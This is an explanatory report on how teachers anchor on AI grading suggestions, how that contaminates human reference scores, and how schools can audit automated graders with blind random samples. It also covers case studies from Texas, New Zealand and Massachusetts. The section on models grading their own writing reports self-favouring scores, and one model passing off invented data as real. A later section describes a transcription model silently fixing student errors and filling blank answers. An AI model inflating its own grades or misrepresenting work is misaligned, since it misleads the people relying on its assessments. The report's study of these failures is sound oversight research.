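In the Greek experiment, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label made teachers less likely to correct a harsh mark. This doesn't necessarily contradict the assistants' impression, because the experiment compared a harsh mark from an AI with the same mark from a colleague, while the assistants were comparing an AI's harsh mistakes with its lenient ones. When the AI's mark was harsh, the Greek teachers who saw it ended up 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.8 points when it was lenient. Harsh AI errors were therefore no harder to correct than lenient ones, although some teachers may just have been reluctant to give anyone a 2.

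The teaching assistants also had to find the mistakes, whereas the Greek teachers did not. Suppose the rubric asks students to explain that a tax burdens both consumers and producers. If the AI marks the explanation as missing, the assistant looks for it, and finding it shows that the AI was wrong. If the AI marks the criterion as satisfied, nothing prompts the assistant to search, so they would have to notice the omission unprompted. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, so they only had to decide how much to change the mark. When making that decision, a teacher who has noticed the harshness may still hold back, perhaps assuming there was a reason for it.

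The reviewers of the teaching videos caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. This goes against the assistants' impression, but there were only 9 generous and 17 harsh errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues suggest making the AI stricter if it has to err in one direction. This is reasonable for comments on a draft, where an assistant checks each one and an unnecessary comment does the student little harm. It is riskier for exam marks, because a student loses marks for every harsh mistake a reviewer doesn't correct.

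### Scoring first, then seeing the model's score

The most direct protection against anchoring is for teachers to score the work before they see the model's score. The video reviewers did this, and very few of their scores moved towards a planted error.

But people may also ignore good suggestions. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) examines a Ghanaian organisation that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Evaluators graded applicants' essays from 1 to 5, then saw GPT-4's grades, half the time with a rationale, and could revise their own. They usually overrode the AI and took slightly longer than evaluators without it, and the organisation's hiring success did not significantly improve. When GPT-4 alone decided who got an interview, hiring success rose by about 11 percentage points, or 73%.

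No group in either experiment saw the AI's score before giving their own, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the order of scoring and seeing the AI's score. Teachers who score first may also anchor on their own scores. Scoring everything first removes most of the time saved by using the model, so a school might do it only for a sample or for grades with serious consequences. These scores can also be used to check the model, because teachers give them before seeing its suggestions.

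### Showing the evidence before the score

A teacher could instead see the relevant passages, decide on a score, and only then see the model's. FeedbackWriter's highlights are meant to help with this, and the assistants used them to find evidence quickly. But the trial compared using the whole system with using no AI, so it can't show whether the highlights helped anyone catch mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?*, participants saw the highlighting together with the verdict. It didn't make them significantly more accurate, and they took several seconds longer on each response.

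Evidence can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language paper with a fictitious report on how much of it an AI had written. Teachers who saw a figure of 87% gave the paper lower marks than those who saw 7%. The difference in percentage marks was larger when the report also suggested a manual review and showed four sentences in red, which were conventional phrases with no obvious errors. An AI-detection report is an accusation rather than a grade, so the effect may be smaller with a grading model, but highlighting what the model relied on could still persuade a teacher that it was right.

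A tool that shows evidence first should therefore include passages that count in the student's favour as well as against. None of these experiments tested the order itself.

### Planted errors, training and easier corrections

Planting known errors, as Dong and colleagues did, is a good way to measure whether reviewers check the model's scores. A school could change a few scores, see how many its teachers correct, and restore the right scores before students receive anything. The test would need to include small errors, since reviewers missed those most often. It would also need to include some correct scores, since a teacher who rejects every score would catch every error without checking any.

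The results for one teacher would be very uncertain. If a teacher catches 4 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. If teachers across a department catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%, assuming they are similarly careful. Dong and colleagues never told the reviewers during the task which errors they had missed, so the experiment can't show that planting errors also makes teachers more careful.

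Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to recognise a model's typical errors, but they did not test such training. Teaching people to do the task well is not enough. All the participants in *AI Knows Best?* had completed a module on effective praise, and many still followed the wrong verdicts. Training that shows teachers a particular grader's mistakes on their own students' work might be more effective, because teachers would know what to check.

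The evidence for making corrections easy is somewhat better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. They weren't teachers, but the same may well apply to a teacher who can accept a score with a click but must write a justification to change it. A grading tool could require the same effort to accept a score as to change it. FeedbackWriter lets assistants reverse a judgement with one click, and they rarely used features that took effort without directly changing the result, such as moving a highlight.

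### Registered follow-ups

The same team designed a further experiment to address two gaps in the first. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a plan to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, a teacher would see no suggestion, an AI's grade, or the same grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI's grades would be wrong. Comparing teachers' marks with those of the group that saw no suggestion would show how much a wrong grade shifts them. The experiment would also test whether a rationale helps teachers reject a wrong grade or makes them more likely to accept it.

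Data collection was due to end by January 2026, but the registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a larger experiment, planned with 3,000 teachers. Teachers mark a real handwritten script without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant the researchers set up to be either fair or harsh. The experiment was due to finish in July 2026, and its registry entry lists no results either.

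## What happens to the human scores when teachers see the model's score first?

When a teacher accepts a wrong score from the model, the effects can go beyond that student's grade. If the school saves it as the human score, it may later be used as a reference score for testing or retraining the same model. The model then looks more accurate than it is, because it is being compared with its own suggestion.

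### A simple illustration

Suppose a teacher working unaided would give an answer y points, the model suggests m, and seeing m moves the teacher a fraction k of the way towards it. A teacher with a k of 0 ignores the suggestion, and one with a k of 1 copies it. The recorded score is

y + k(m − y),

so the gap between the recorded score and the model's is only (1 − k) times the real one.

If the teacher's own judgement (y) is 8, the model's score (m) is 5 and k is 0.5, the teacher records 8 + 0.5 × (5 − 8) = 6.5. The model's score is 3 points below the teacher's own judgement, but the school measures an error of 1.5 because it compares the model's score with the recorded one. Measures that square the gaps, such as QWK, understate the error even more, because the squared gap falls from 9 to 2.25.

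Teachers who see the same suggestion also seem to agree more with each other. A second teacher who would have given the answer 6 records 5.5, so the two are now 1 point apart instead of 2. If the school requires teachers to be within 1 point of each other, they pass a check they would have failed unaided. The same would happen if the suggestion were a random number, as long as both teachers saw the same one. (If only one teacher follows the suggestion, they may agree less. Two teachers who would both have given 8 would record 6.5 and 8.)

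Comparing the model's error with the disagreement between teachers can still work if the pull is equally strong on everyone, because both figures shrink by the same proportion. In the example, the model is 2 points from the two teachers on average, and the teachers are 2 points apart. After they see the model's suggestion, both figures fall to 1. But if a school compared the new error of 1 with a disagreement of 2 that it measured before it had the model, it would wrongly conclude that the model is much closer to the teachers than they are to each other.

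### How strong is the pull on real graders?

Murphy (1979) measured this pull using another examiner's marks instead of a model's. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) gives the average gap between the new and original marks as 5.51 marks for the clean scripts and 2.74 for the others, which implies a k of about 0.5.

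*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) found that visible marks had a stronger influence in two school exams. When senior examiners re-marked English scripts out of 40, their marks differed from the originals by an average of 5.64 when the original marks were hidden and 1.84 when they were visible. In Classical Greek, marked out of 60, the average differences were 1.97 and 0.67. Both sets of results imply a k of about two thirds.

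A principal examiner settled any gap larger than 10% of the available marks. In English, 51.5% of the clean scripts needed this, but only 11.5% of those with visible marks did. Examiners who saw the marks also saw the original comments, so good reasons in the comments may have persuaded some of them. Seeing the marks didn't save time, as examiners marked five or six scripts an hour with or without them.

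The Ghanaian recruitment experiment is a more direct test, because evaluators graded each essay answer from 1 to 5 before and after seeing GPT-4's grade. Awuah and colleagues found that GPT-4's grade matched 36% of the evaluators' first grades and 47.7% of their final ones, although GPT-4's own grades were the same in both comparisons. Two evaluators who graded the same answer separately agreed 44% of the time, which is more often than GPT-4 matched their first grades but less often than it matched their final ones.

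The pull was also stronger downwards than upwards. Evaluators revised their grade 62% of the time when GPT-4's was lower and 23% of the time when it was higher. Taking the size of the revisions into account, k was roughly 0.6 downwards and 0.2 upwards. Even a model whose errors balance out would then lower the recorded scores. If half its suggestions were 1 point too high and half 1 point too low, half the recorded scores would be 0.2 points too high and half 0.6 too low, an average of 0.2 too low. However, GPT-4 usually gave higher grades than the evaluators, so its rare lower grades may have been unusually convincing.

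### Labels that people gave with a model's help

The largest change in a model's measured accuracy comes from an experiment outside education. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people recruited online. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. There were 20 possible labels, such as "Employers" for someone whose employer had influenced their decision, and an excerpt could have several. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

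One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three ways:

- as a list of suggested tags under the excerpt
- as the same list, described as coming from AI
- as labels already highlighted on the answer form.

The researchers measured GPT-4's accuracy with the F1 score. For example, if GPT-4 gives a label to 20 excerpts, people give it to 10, and 8 excerpts get it from both, F1 is 2 × 8 ÷ (20 + 10) ≈ 0.53.

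Averaged over all labels, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when compared with the choices of people who worked unaided and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. It stayed at 0.81 for a label about life after the pandemic, where GPT-4 and the unaided group already agreed well.

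When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it suggested. When they saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. All five annotators chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators is poor evidence of reliability if they have all seen the same suggestions.

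The suggestions didn't save time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. With the suggestions, people felt more confident in their answers but did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

The suggestions would also have changed what a reader learned from the conversations. People found 4 excerpts in which someone based their vaccination decision on data when they worked unaided, and 19 when they had GPT-4's list. If a teacher used scores assigned with a model's help to decide what a class should practise, the model could also influence the next lesson.

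The participants were crowdworkers labelling conversations, not teachers marking to a familiar rubric. The task was deliberately ambiguous, which gave the suggestions more room to influence people. Experts might resist them more. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would probably agree more with unaided people, leaving less room for its measured accuracy to rise.

### Comparing two models on one model's scores

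Assisted scores can also mislead a school that is choosing between graders. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) compared two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They made three reference versions of 360 sentences from English learners' essays. For one, a trained student analysed each sentence from scratch and another corrected the result. Students made the other two by correcting each parser's output.

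The two parsers were equally accurate, at about 82%, when measured against the version people had made from scratch. Each parser scored 88% or 89% against the corrected version of its own output, about 4 percentage points more than the other parser scored against that version. The students didn't know whether they were correcting a program or a person, so their bias toward the output they were shown didn't depend on trust in machines.

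If a school compares a new grader with its current one using scores from teachers who saw the current grader's suggestions, the current grader has the same advantage. It could win the comparison even if the new grader is better.

### Retraining on the recorded scores

A school or company might also use the recorded scores to retrain the model. In the simplest case, the retrained model gives each answer the score the teacher recorded last time. The table continues the earlier example with k at 0.5. The teacher's own standard stays fixed on the left, and on the right it moves a fifth of the way towards the model's score after each round.

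| Round | Teacher's own score (fixed) | Model | Recorded | Teacher's own score (moving) | Model | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.25 | 7.63 | 7.22 | 6.95 | 7.09 |
| After many rounds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

If the standard stays fixed, the model eventually reaches the teacher's own score despite the contaminated data, because each correction moves it part of the way. Each round leaves k times the previous error, so progress is slow when the pull is strong. If k is 0.9, the model is still about 1 point too low after ten rounds of retraining. The school might see no need to retrain at all, since the first measured error would be only 0.3 points.

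If k is 1, the model never improves. This applies to any score a teacher accepts unread, and to any score that routing software accepts without a teacher if the school later treats it as a human score.

When the teacher's standard moves too, the teacher's and model's scores meet at 7.14, and the final scores agree perfectly even though the standard has dropped by almost a point. The measured error also falls faster, to 0.45 points in the second round, compared with 0.75 when the standard is fixed. With a k of 0.9, the scores would meet at 6. A lower standard isn't necessarily worse, since the teacher may have been too generous to begin with, but agreement between teacher and model doesn't show whether that was the case.

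Awuah and colleagues found that evaluators relied on GPT-4 less as they graded more applications. At first, the evaluators' own grades favoured essays written with a language model about as much as GPT-4's did, but their preference weakened over time. Standards therefore don't have to drift towards the model, though the study covered a single recruitment season and the organisation didn't retrain GPT-4 on the evaluators' grades.

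### When a second model sees the first score

Using a second model as a check doesn't avoid anchoring if its prompt includes the first score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below 4, the lowest passing score.

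Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The drop didn't always follow the formula for the teacher's pull. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

Warnings did not always work. On one summary, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score left the drop about as large as before, and asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger. But when GPT-4.1 classified business messages, a similar warning prevented the loss of accuracy that a wrong earlier label had caused.

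A second model can also fail as a check on the first. An older model had labelled 222 of the messages wrongly, and GPT-4.1 labelled 22% of these correctly without seeing the older model's label, but only 11% when its prompt included that label.

None of this was student work, all the earlier scores were low, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the other added details. Still, the set-up closely resembles giving a grader a student's second draft along with the score for the first. A student who improved the essay might get too little credit for the improvement. The simplest protection is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt, which Kapetanovic and colleagues also recommend.

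### Models that grade their own writing

A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) gave seven models a project based on an assignment for third-year statistics students. All seven then graded the results with a slightly shortened version of the course's rubric. On average, a model scored its own final project about 9 percentage points higher than the other six did.

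Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own projects 37 points higher than the other models did, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. These gaps partly reflect how strictly each model grades in general, since Haiku was generous to most models and Opus was strict with all of them. General strictness can't explain the average gap of 9 points as easily. Every model graded the same projects, so the positive gaps of generous models should be offset by the negative gaps of stricter ones.

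A model can score its own work too high without recognising or favouring it, since it may miss the faults it tends to make. Haiku often presented invented data as real, for which the rubric gives zero. Opus gave Haiku's first projects an average of 2%, but Haiku gave them 54%.

This could matter in schools if students write with the same model that grades their work. It is also a reason not to let a model produce the reference answers or scores used to test it.

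### Could the suggestion make the human score better?

Teachers' scores are noisy, so moving towards a model's score might bring them closer to what the work deserves. Suppose the teacher's score and the model's are each typically 2 points off, with unrelated errors. A score halfway between them is typically off by √(2² + 2²) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4 points. But if the model also marks every answer 3 points too low, the halfway score is 1.5 points too low on average, and its typical error is √(1.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points, slightly more than the teacher's 2 points.

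There is good evidence that seeing an earlier mark can help examiners mark more accurately. In 2015 Ofqual had 32 senior examiners re-mark 280 scripts from three exams in several ways. It estimated each script's true score by averaging the marks of several examiners who had not seen the original mark. Examiners who reviewed the original mark came closer to this average than those who re-marked the script blind, even though the average included the blind marks and so favoured them. Pairs of examiners who marked blind and then resolved their differences did best, with 86% of their marks within 2 marks of the estimated true score, compared with 74% of the original marks.

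The original marks came from trained examiners, though, and a model's suggestions may be less accurate or wrong in the same way on every script. To find out whether the suggestions help, a school needs a standard that they haven't influenced. More agreement between teachers isn't enough, since showing them all the same random number could also produce it. Yeadon and colleagues found that human markers barely agreed on the Durham essays. Seeing a model's marks might have brought those markers closer together without helping them rank the essays better.

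In Ghana, the essay grades could be compared with scores from interviewers who had not graded the essays and did not know how each application had been assessed. Among applicants who came to an interview, GPT-4's essay grades predicted the interview scores better than the evaluators' first grades did. The grades that evaluators gave with GPT-4's help were better predictors than their first grades, but worse than GPT-4's own. GPT-4's suggestions therefore probably improved the evaluators' grades a little, although hiring success didn't significantly improve.

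Berzak and colleagues found the opposite for the parsers. Judges who had not worked on a sentence chose between the different analyses without knowing where each came from. They preferred the version that people had made from scratch in 57% to 64% of disagreements. This preference was strongest where a student had approved a suggestion that only one parser had made, and weak or absent where both parsers had made the same suggestion.

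A school could run a similar test by having some teachers score work with the suggestions and others without them. A panel that has seen neither the suggestions nor the names would then judge the differences. The registered trial by Goulas and colleagues will also compare how much grades vary between teachers with and without suggestions. It includes deliberately wrong suggestions, which should help show whether teachers are agreeing on the right grade if their agreement increases.

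Even if suggestions improve the grades, the assisted grades are a poor test of the model. In the example with unrelated errors, the model is typically 2 points from the score the work deserves, but only 1.4 points from the assisted score, because the model's own score makes up half of it. A single blind score makes the model's error look too large, typically √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points, because the teacher's error adds to the model's. With the average of four blind scores, the measured error would be about 2.2 points, much closer to the true 2. A school could therefore reasonably give students the assisted score but leave it out of the data it uses to check the model.

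## How can a grader be checked once it is in use?

Before a school adopts a grader, its teachers mark everything, so there are plenty of human scores to compare with the model's. Afterwards, the school loses most of this source of comparison, because teachers either see the model's suggestion first, which pulls their own scores towards it, or mark only the answers that the routing software sends them. To find out whether the grader still works, the school has to arrange for teachers to mark some answers without seeing the model's scores.

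### Why the remaining human scores mislead

Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers. The routing software accepts 800 of the scores and sends the other 200 answers to teachers, who mark them blind. They find that the model was off by two marks or more, a serious error, on 40 of the 200. The school could be in either of these situations:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the 200 answers sent to teachers | 40 | 40 |
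| Serious errors in the 800 accepted scores | 8 | 80 |
| Error rate over all 1,000 answers | 4.8% | 12% |

The school's records look the same in both situations, because nobody has marked the accepted answers. But in situation B, ten times as many students keep a seriously wrong score.

Estimating the model's error rate from the 200 answers alone gives 40 ÷ 200 = 20%, which is too high in both situations because the software picked out the answers the model was most likely to get wrong. Treating every accepted score as correct gives 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%, which is too low in both.

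A test run before the grader was in use helps only if nothing important has changed since. New questions, different students or a model update could move the school from situation A to situation B while teachers still find 40 errors in every 200 answers.

### Scoring a random sample blind

To check a grader in use, a computer should draw a random sample that includes accepted answers, since a teacher would tend to pick answers that look suspicious. Two people should then score each answer separately, without seeing the model's score or each other's. The average of their scores is a better standard than one person's score, and the gap between the two shows how much disagreement is normal on this task.

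In the example, teachers have already marked the 200 uncertain answers blind, so the school can draw its whole sample from the other 800. If it checks 100 of these and finds 3 serious errors, it can expect about 24 among all 800. Adding the 40 errors found among the uncertain answers gives 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%. Pooling all the answers people have marked would give 43 errors in 300, or 14%, because the uncertain answers make up two thirds of that pool but only a fifth of the exam.

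The school might also find no serious errors in its 100 answers. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so a clean sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of about 3%. More than 20 of the 800 students could still have a seriously wrong score. For a clean sample, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, which is 1% for 300 answers and 0.3% for 1,000. With 5 errors in 100 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

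These limits depend on how many answers people check and hardly at all on how many the model grades. Double-marking 300 answers is a small job for a national exam, but many teachers collect fewer than that for an assignment. Schools that use the same grader with the same rubric could pool their samples. To learn how the grader scores a particular group, such as students still learning English, a school needs a large enough sample from that group.

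### Combining many model scores with a few human ones

Sometimes a school or exam board wants to know about a whole group of students, for example its average score. The model's average covers everyone but may be biased. The average of a blind sample is unbiased but imprecise. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimated average = model's average over all answers + average of (human score − model score) in the blind sample.

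Suppose a model grades 10,000 answers out of 10 and its average score is 6.8. In a random sample of 100 answers, blind human scores average 6.4 and the model's average 6.9, so the model scores 0.5 points higher on average. Subtracting this gap from the model's overall average gives an estimated human average of 6.8 − 0.5 = 6.3 for all 10,000 answers. The estimate is slightly below 6.4 because the sampled answers were probably better than usual, since the model gave them an average of 6.9, compared with 6.8 overall.

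The combined estimate is more precise than the average of the human scores alone. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2. If the gaps between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1. The model's average over all 10,000 answers adds no sampling error because the exam board knows it exactly. Without the model, people would have to mark about 400 answers to achieve the same precision.

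The method helps only if the gaps vary less than the human scores do. When human and model scores are equally spread out, the number of human scores needed falls to 2 × (1 − correlation) times the original number:

| Correlation between model and human | Human scores needed to match 100 without the model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 20 |

A model that marks every answer 2 points too low does no harm here, because the gap term cancels a constant bias, but a model that ranks answers badly does harm. The models that marked the Brazilian essays had correlations of about 0.5 with the human marks, so they would have saved almost no human marking. With a correlation below 0.5, the basic formula is worse than ignoring the model. A refined version avoids this by multiplying the model's scores by a weight, estimated from the sample, that shrinks towards zero when the model is uninformative.

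The sample must also be random, and the human markers must not see the model's scores. If they had seen those scores and moved their own halfway towards them, the average gap would have been −0.25 and the estimate 6.55 instead of 6.3. The same formula works for a pass rate if each pass counts as 1 and each fail as 0. It corrects only the group's figure and leaves individual students' wrong scores unchanged.

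### Texas: a random tenth of the answers

Texas has people score a random sample of answers as part of the routine scoring of its state tests. It uses an older type of scoring engine, but an LLM grader could go through the same checks. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine scored 9.7 million answers in reading and writing tests and that people then scored 28.2% of them. About a tenth of all answers were sent to people at random. The rest of the 28.2% were sent because the engine's confidence was low or the answer was unusual, such as one with many words that were not in the engine's training data.

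The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score is the one that counts. A second person scores a quarter of the short answers that reach people, and all the essays. The table shows how often two scores for a short answer matched exactly, averaged over the 16 questions.

| Short answers | Two people | Engine and person |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

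If Texas had kept only the low-confidence answers, the engine would have looked clearly worse than a person. In the random sample, it agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, although an expert had already settled some of the disagreements in the human scores it was compared with. The two rows also give a rough agreement rate for the answers the engine was confident about. Low-confidence answers made up about 18% of the short answers left after the random sample was drawn, so agreement on the others must have been about (87.1 − 0.18 × 72.5) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 90%.

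The engine's part-scores for essays, which were out of 4 or 6, differed from the human scorers' by two points or more in 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the question. All of these questions still met the agency's standard, which sets limits for QWK and for the difference between average scores, but not for large differences on individual essays.

A few days after testing closed, the agency's contractor also retrained the engine on the human scores already available from the random sample, then rescored every answer. The scorers had not seen the engine's scores, so the engine was not trained on its own suggestions. However, 29% of the short answers in the random sample had gone into retraining the engine or setting it up, which may have inflated the measured agreement. Agreement was similar, at 87.8%, on answers kept out of the training, but two people had agreed on most of these, so they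 were probably easier to score.

Staff compare the engine's scores with human scores every day during testing. After the results come out, parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets a fee for this, which the agency waives if the score changes. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, scores went up for about a third of the rescored Dallas answers. Districts have good reason to pick scores that look too low, so this share isn't the engine's error rate, and appeals rarely reveal scores that are too high.

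### New Zealand: people re-mark the borderline scripts

New Zealand's students have to pass a writing test to earn the country's main school qualification. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used automated scoring for all digital entries since May 2025, as its *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* explains. In the first round, 43 experienced markers re-marked 20,128 pieces of writing without seeing the automated scores. NZQA chose pieces that were close to the pass mark or for which the model's confidence was low. Its chief executive, Grant Klinkum, told the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) that the human mark would prevail in any disagreement.

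This is a good use of markers' time, because a one-point error near the boundary can change a student's result. But if the model confidently gives a good essay a total far below the pass mark, neither rule would send that essay to a person. In the first round of 2026, when the authority's own model did the scoring, markers also re-marked a sample of scripts that the model had scored 1 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. This makes such errors easier to find, though most scripts with confident scores still had no human mark.

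The authority commissioned an independent study, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), which analysed 32,406 of the re-marked answers from that round. The model's score on a criterion matched the human score exactly 79.6% of the time, and its total out of 16 was within one point of the human total for 84.5% of answers. Dong and Darr judge the model fit for continued use, but warn that these figures don't estimate its performance on all answers, because the authority deliberately chose difficult ones.

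The same problem affects comparisons over time. Exact agreement rose from 72.7% in the previous round, perhaps because retraining improved the model. But the earlier sample included no scripts chosen for a score of 1 or 4, and the questions, students and markers had also changed. With a random sample in both rounds, the authority could at least have ruled out its selection of scripts as a cause of the increase. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample and reconsidering how many borderline scripts people need to mark, since the model agrees well with people on those scripts.

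Reviewers can also look for scores that are far from the human ones. In a first review of the model, NZCER (2026), the country's educational research council, found six such outliers and asked the authority to investigate them. The authority has since added automatic checks for problems with an essay's text, so that people can mark the affected scripts.

### Massachusetts: a teacher finds an error

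In the summer of 2025, a primary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state tests didn't fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-marked three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved a 6. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that the state then found about 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays and blamed a temporary technical fault. Its contractor rescored the affected essays. The state had said the errors affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

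The teacher could report the problem because Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and time to question them. The state also used human scorers as a check. The state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes an automated first score for every essay in grades 3 to 8 and a human score for 10% of them. In grade 10, every essay gets both an automated score and a human one. The description doesn't specify whether the human scorers see the automated score.

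If the 10% sample was random and the fault was spread evenly, about 140 of the wrong scores should have been among the essays that people checked. It isn't clear whether anyone noticed them. They would be hard to see in a summary of 75,000 essays, because even if each score was 6 points too low, the average gap would have changed by only 140 × 6 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 0.01 points. Checking only averages and agreement rates can therefore miss a fault that makes a small number of scores badly wrong. A rule that someone must investigate every gap of three points or more would probably have exposed this fault.

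Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for tests with serious consequences. A larger sample would catch more wrong scores, but 10% was more than enough to show that something had gone wrong. With 1,400 errors in 750,000 essays, a random sample of about 1,600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The state is keeping its mixture of automated and human scoring for 2027 and, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, will extend it that year to a new kind of question that asks for one or two paragraphs.

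### When there is no expert score to compare with

In testing, a validity argument is the case that a score measures what it should, and agreement with human scores is only part of it. For human marking, the evidence includes how examiners train and how well they agree with each other. For an older scoring engine, developers can also show that the features in its formula relate to good writing. Generative AI has no such formula, so an exam board that uses it needs additional evidence, such as repeated scores for the same answers, results for different groups of students, and a record of the exact prompt and model version.

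Sometimes the human scores used to check a grader are themselves weak evidence. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a grader on calculus quizzes taken by nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed photographs of the students' handwritten answers, then graded the transcriptions. The researchers had no expert-scored answers, and human graders disagreed about borderline and unusual solutions. They therefore compared the model's scores with those of the course's teaching assistants, surveyed the students, and asked more than 20 outside reviewers to judge the model's feedback.

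The scores agreed closely with the teaching assistants', and the reviewers found most of the feedback correct or acceptable. Together, the evidence is more convincing than any one source alone because each source has a different weakness. Teaching assistants in a hurry can be inconsistent, students who are still learning calculus may not recognise a mistake, and the reviewers were judging feedback they had already seen.

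The model graded each solution twice, with a detailed rubric and a more flexible one, and the student received the higher score. This brought the scores closer to the teaching assistants' than either rubric did alone. It may have given students credit for valid methods that one rubric missed. But if the teaching assistants were generous, taking the higher score would also bring the model closer to them, even if students didn't deserve the extra points. Comparing the model's scores with those of two experts who mark a random sample blind could help settle this.

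People checking the grader would need to mark the students' original pages. The model's typed copy was too inaccurate for grading in 27 of 171 difficult solutions. In rare cases the model corrected a student's mistake while copying it, and when an answer box was blank it sometimes wrote a full solution. Someone who checked only the typed copy would agree with the model's score and miss the error.

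### AI scores as research data

Researchers who use AI to score their data face the same problem. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem by replying to an email from their boss. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. People with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.14 with it. The project used both AI-assisted and manual grading.

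Manual scores are especially valuable in an experiment like this. If an AI grader were equally harsh to everyone, the comparison between groups would still be right. But models tend to overrate their own writing, and only one group had help from a model, so the grader might score that group too high. It could also exaggerate the narrowing of the gap if less educated participants copied more of the assistant's text.

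Prediction-powered inference can correct for this if each group has its own blind sample. Suppose an AI grader gives an average of 7.5 to replies written with the assistant and 6.0 to those written without it, a difference of 1.5 points. Human graders, who don't know which replies are which, score the first group 0.8 points lower than the AI grader did and the second group 0.2 points lower. The corrected averages are 6.7 and 5.8, so the difference falls to 0.9 points. If the researchers had instead subtracted the average gap across both groups, 0.5 points, from every score, the difference would still be 1.5.
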